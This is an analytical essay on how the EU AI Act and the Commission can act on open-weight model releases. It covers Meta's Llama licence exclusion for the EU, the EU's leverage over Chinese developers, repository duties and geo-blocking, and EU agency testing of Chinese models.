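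According to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*, Meta offered the weights on its own site and on Hugging Face. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence for the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the models.

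In August 2026, Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* still listed the restriction for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. The FAQ's EU section covers only Llama, so it doesn't show which terms apply to Meta's newer Muse models.

The FAQ shows that such a clause needs several exceptions. A company based outside the EU may use the models even if it has a European affiliate, but the affiliate may not take part in the development. Developers in the company's own EU office may work with the models. An EU resident who works for a non-EU company may use them at work, but not for personal projects.

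Meta also lets companies based outside the EU sell products containing the models to European customers. Paragraph 59 requires the developer to rule out such products too, so Meta's exclusion is probably too narrow to satisfy it. If a company put such a product on the EU market, Meta would still be the provider under the Commission's reading. But Meta wrote the clause before the guidelines came out, and a developer that wanted to stay outside the Act could easily write a stricter one.

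The clause was at least partly a reaction to something other than the AI Act, and may not have been a reaction to the Act at all. In 2024, Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* quoted a Meta spokesperson who blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns* cites an Axios report that Meta wanted to avoid penalties under privacy law. EU regulators had said that Meta might be breaking that law by training models on data from Facebook and Instagram.

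Meta can do little to check whether Europeans respect the restriction. It states in the FAQ that it cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or what comes out. A bank in Frankfurt will probably obey the licence because its lawyers read it, but someone planning a cyberattack has no reason to.

### What leverage the EU has over Chinese developers

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, and their developers' dealings with the AI Office are only partly public. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in August 2025, though companies can join later. A separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, had about 190 signatories by August 2026. Huxiu reports that no Chinese model developers were among them, but a company's decision about labelling is poor evidence of how it handles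 systemic risks.

The names of the Chinese companies that received information requests are not public. Article 54 doesn't require providers to announce their EU representatives, so outsiders can't easily tell which Chinese developers have one. Some may not need one because of the open-source exemption.

Under Article 54, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office can address a provider's representative instead of the provider on all compliance matters. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaching its duties, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. A representative who learned that a developer was about to upload a dangerous model without testing it might therefore alert the office beforehand, but resigning would not stop the upload.

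Fines are a weaker threat to a developer with no bank account, office or customers in the EU. The Commission can enforce a fine through the courts of the member states, but such a developer has little there for a court to seize. The fine could in theory be large even for a company with no European sales, because the maximum depends on worldwide turnover.

Some Chinese developers do have European business to lose. Huxiu reports that Siemens has expanded its cooperation with Alibaba's cloud company and built Qwen models into its industrial software. Alibaba could lose that partnership if it fell out with the Commission. DeepSeek's European users may give the Commission less leverage. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it switched to DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek may earn nothing when a company runs its weights on its own machines.

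European companies also offer Chinese models to their own customers. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) found that the French company Mistral offers Zhipu's GLM. The Commission can reach Mistral easily, but hosting GLM does not normally make Mistral the model's provider. If Zhipu clearly excluded the EU market and Mistral built GLM into a European product, the provider's duties could pass to Mistral. Mistral would then have a good reason to ask Zhipu for test results or to drop the model.

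Companies that build on a model can also report its provider for suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55, using the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The channel is mainly useful after publication, when these companies have the model and can see what is missing. A complaint could still help before the provider's next release if it showed that the provider had skipped its tests the last time.

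The Chinese government has the most direct power over these developers. According to Huxiu, it is considering restrictions on exporting frontier models. The article suggests that Chinese companies face a dilemma, because promoting their weights in Europe could hasten such restrictions, while staying away from EU codes makes compliance there more expensive. A Chinese export ban could stop a developer from publishing weights anywhere abroad. The EU might welcome that if the model were dangerous, but it would not control when or why Beijing used the ban.

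### Repositories and copies

A repository is not the provider of the models it hosts, so it doesn't have to notify the Commission, test a model or check whether the uploader has done either.

A repository may have duties under the Digital Services Act instead. That law requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, and a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such content and leaves it up. The law defines illegal content broadly enough that weights uploaded against a Commission order might qualify. This use of the law is untested, and people can normally report a file only after it is online.

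Repositories can block access from a region. When Llama 3.2 came out, Durner found a notice on the Hugging Face pages for the multimodal models saying that Meta had disallowed access in the EU (*Multi-modal Llama EU availability*). Hugging Face enforced the block, which Meta had chosen. An order to the developer could lead to the same kind of block even if the Commission had no power over Hugging Face.

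Blocking EU users from the download page keeps out people who respect the block and those who don't know how to get around it. Anyone else can use a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country, or get the file from someone who has already downloaded it. Once copies circulate, blocking the original page mainly makes honest use harder. The block also would not affect users outside the EU.

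A repository could help much more before the first download. If the Commission told Hugging Face that it was about to issue an order against a developer, Hugging Face might agree to hold the upload for a few days. But the AI Act doesn't require it to, and the developer could publish on its own website or on a Chinese repository such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

### The EU's tests of Chinese models

EU bodies have begun examining Chinese weights. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three EU officials confirmed this to Politico. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, is studying Chinese models alongside leading American and European ones. ENISA is testing "a couple" of Chinese models, according to its executive director, Juhan Lepassaar.

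The JRC's work looks like research, not supervision or preparation for a purchase. Commission spokesperson Maciej Berestecki said that the study covered the models' abilities, shortcomings and risks. The JRC runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access, which the Commission could demand in a formal evaluation under Article 92. Berestecki also said that the Commission did not plan to use the models in its daily work, so a planned purchase is an unlikely reason for the study. Another official said that safety and security were not the main focus. Lepassaar's reported remarks do not explain ENISA's purpose or suggest that it is enforcing the AI Act.

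The reported tests use weights that anyone can already download, but they could still help the AI Office later. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the JRC has set up a pool of experts to advise the office on which models belong in the systemic-risk class. If the JRC found that a developer's published model was close to a dangerous level of cyber capability, the office would have a reason to ask about the developer's next model before its release.

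The testing platform that the JRC and ENISA are building may not help much with urgent evaluations either. Stanciuc describes it as a place where organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and health can try AI tools on mock networks. Testers could presumably adapt it to examine an unpublished model, but that does not seem to be its main purpose.

### Whether a developer would delay the release everywhere

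The best argument that an EU order could matter abroad is commercial. A large developer may prefer a single worldwide release to avoid maintaining two licences, confusing its users or shutting European companies out of its ecosystem. If the Commission asked such a developer to wait two weeks, it might delay the release everywhere.

Meta's experience gives this argument some support. According to *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns*, the company kept its text-only Llama 3.1 models available in the EU even as it announced that it would exclude later multimodal ones. Its FAQ also shows how awkward such a split is for international companies. The exception for products suggests that Meta did not want to lose European customers entirely.

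But when Meta had to choose, it released the weights elsewhere and left the EU out. It did so because of uncertainty about regulation, without an order against a particular model. This choice is better evidence of what a developer would do than its general preference for a single release.

Whether a developer waits or excludes the EU probably depends most on the length of the delay. Moonshot's ten-day hosted preview of Kimi K3 suggests that a similar wait at the Commission's request need not ruin a launch. A developer with European customers might accept such a wait to avoid a dispute. If the Commission asked for six months, competitors could publish better models in the meantime, and excluding the EU would look much more attractive. Because an interim order needs no end date, the developer can't be sure that a short wait will be enough.
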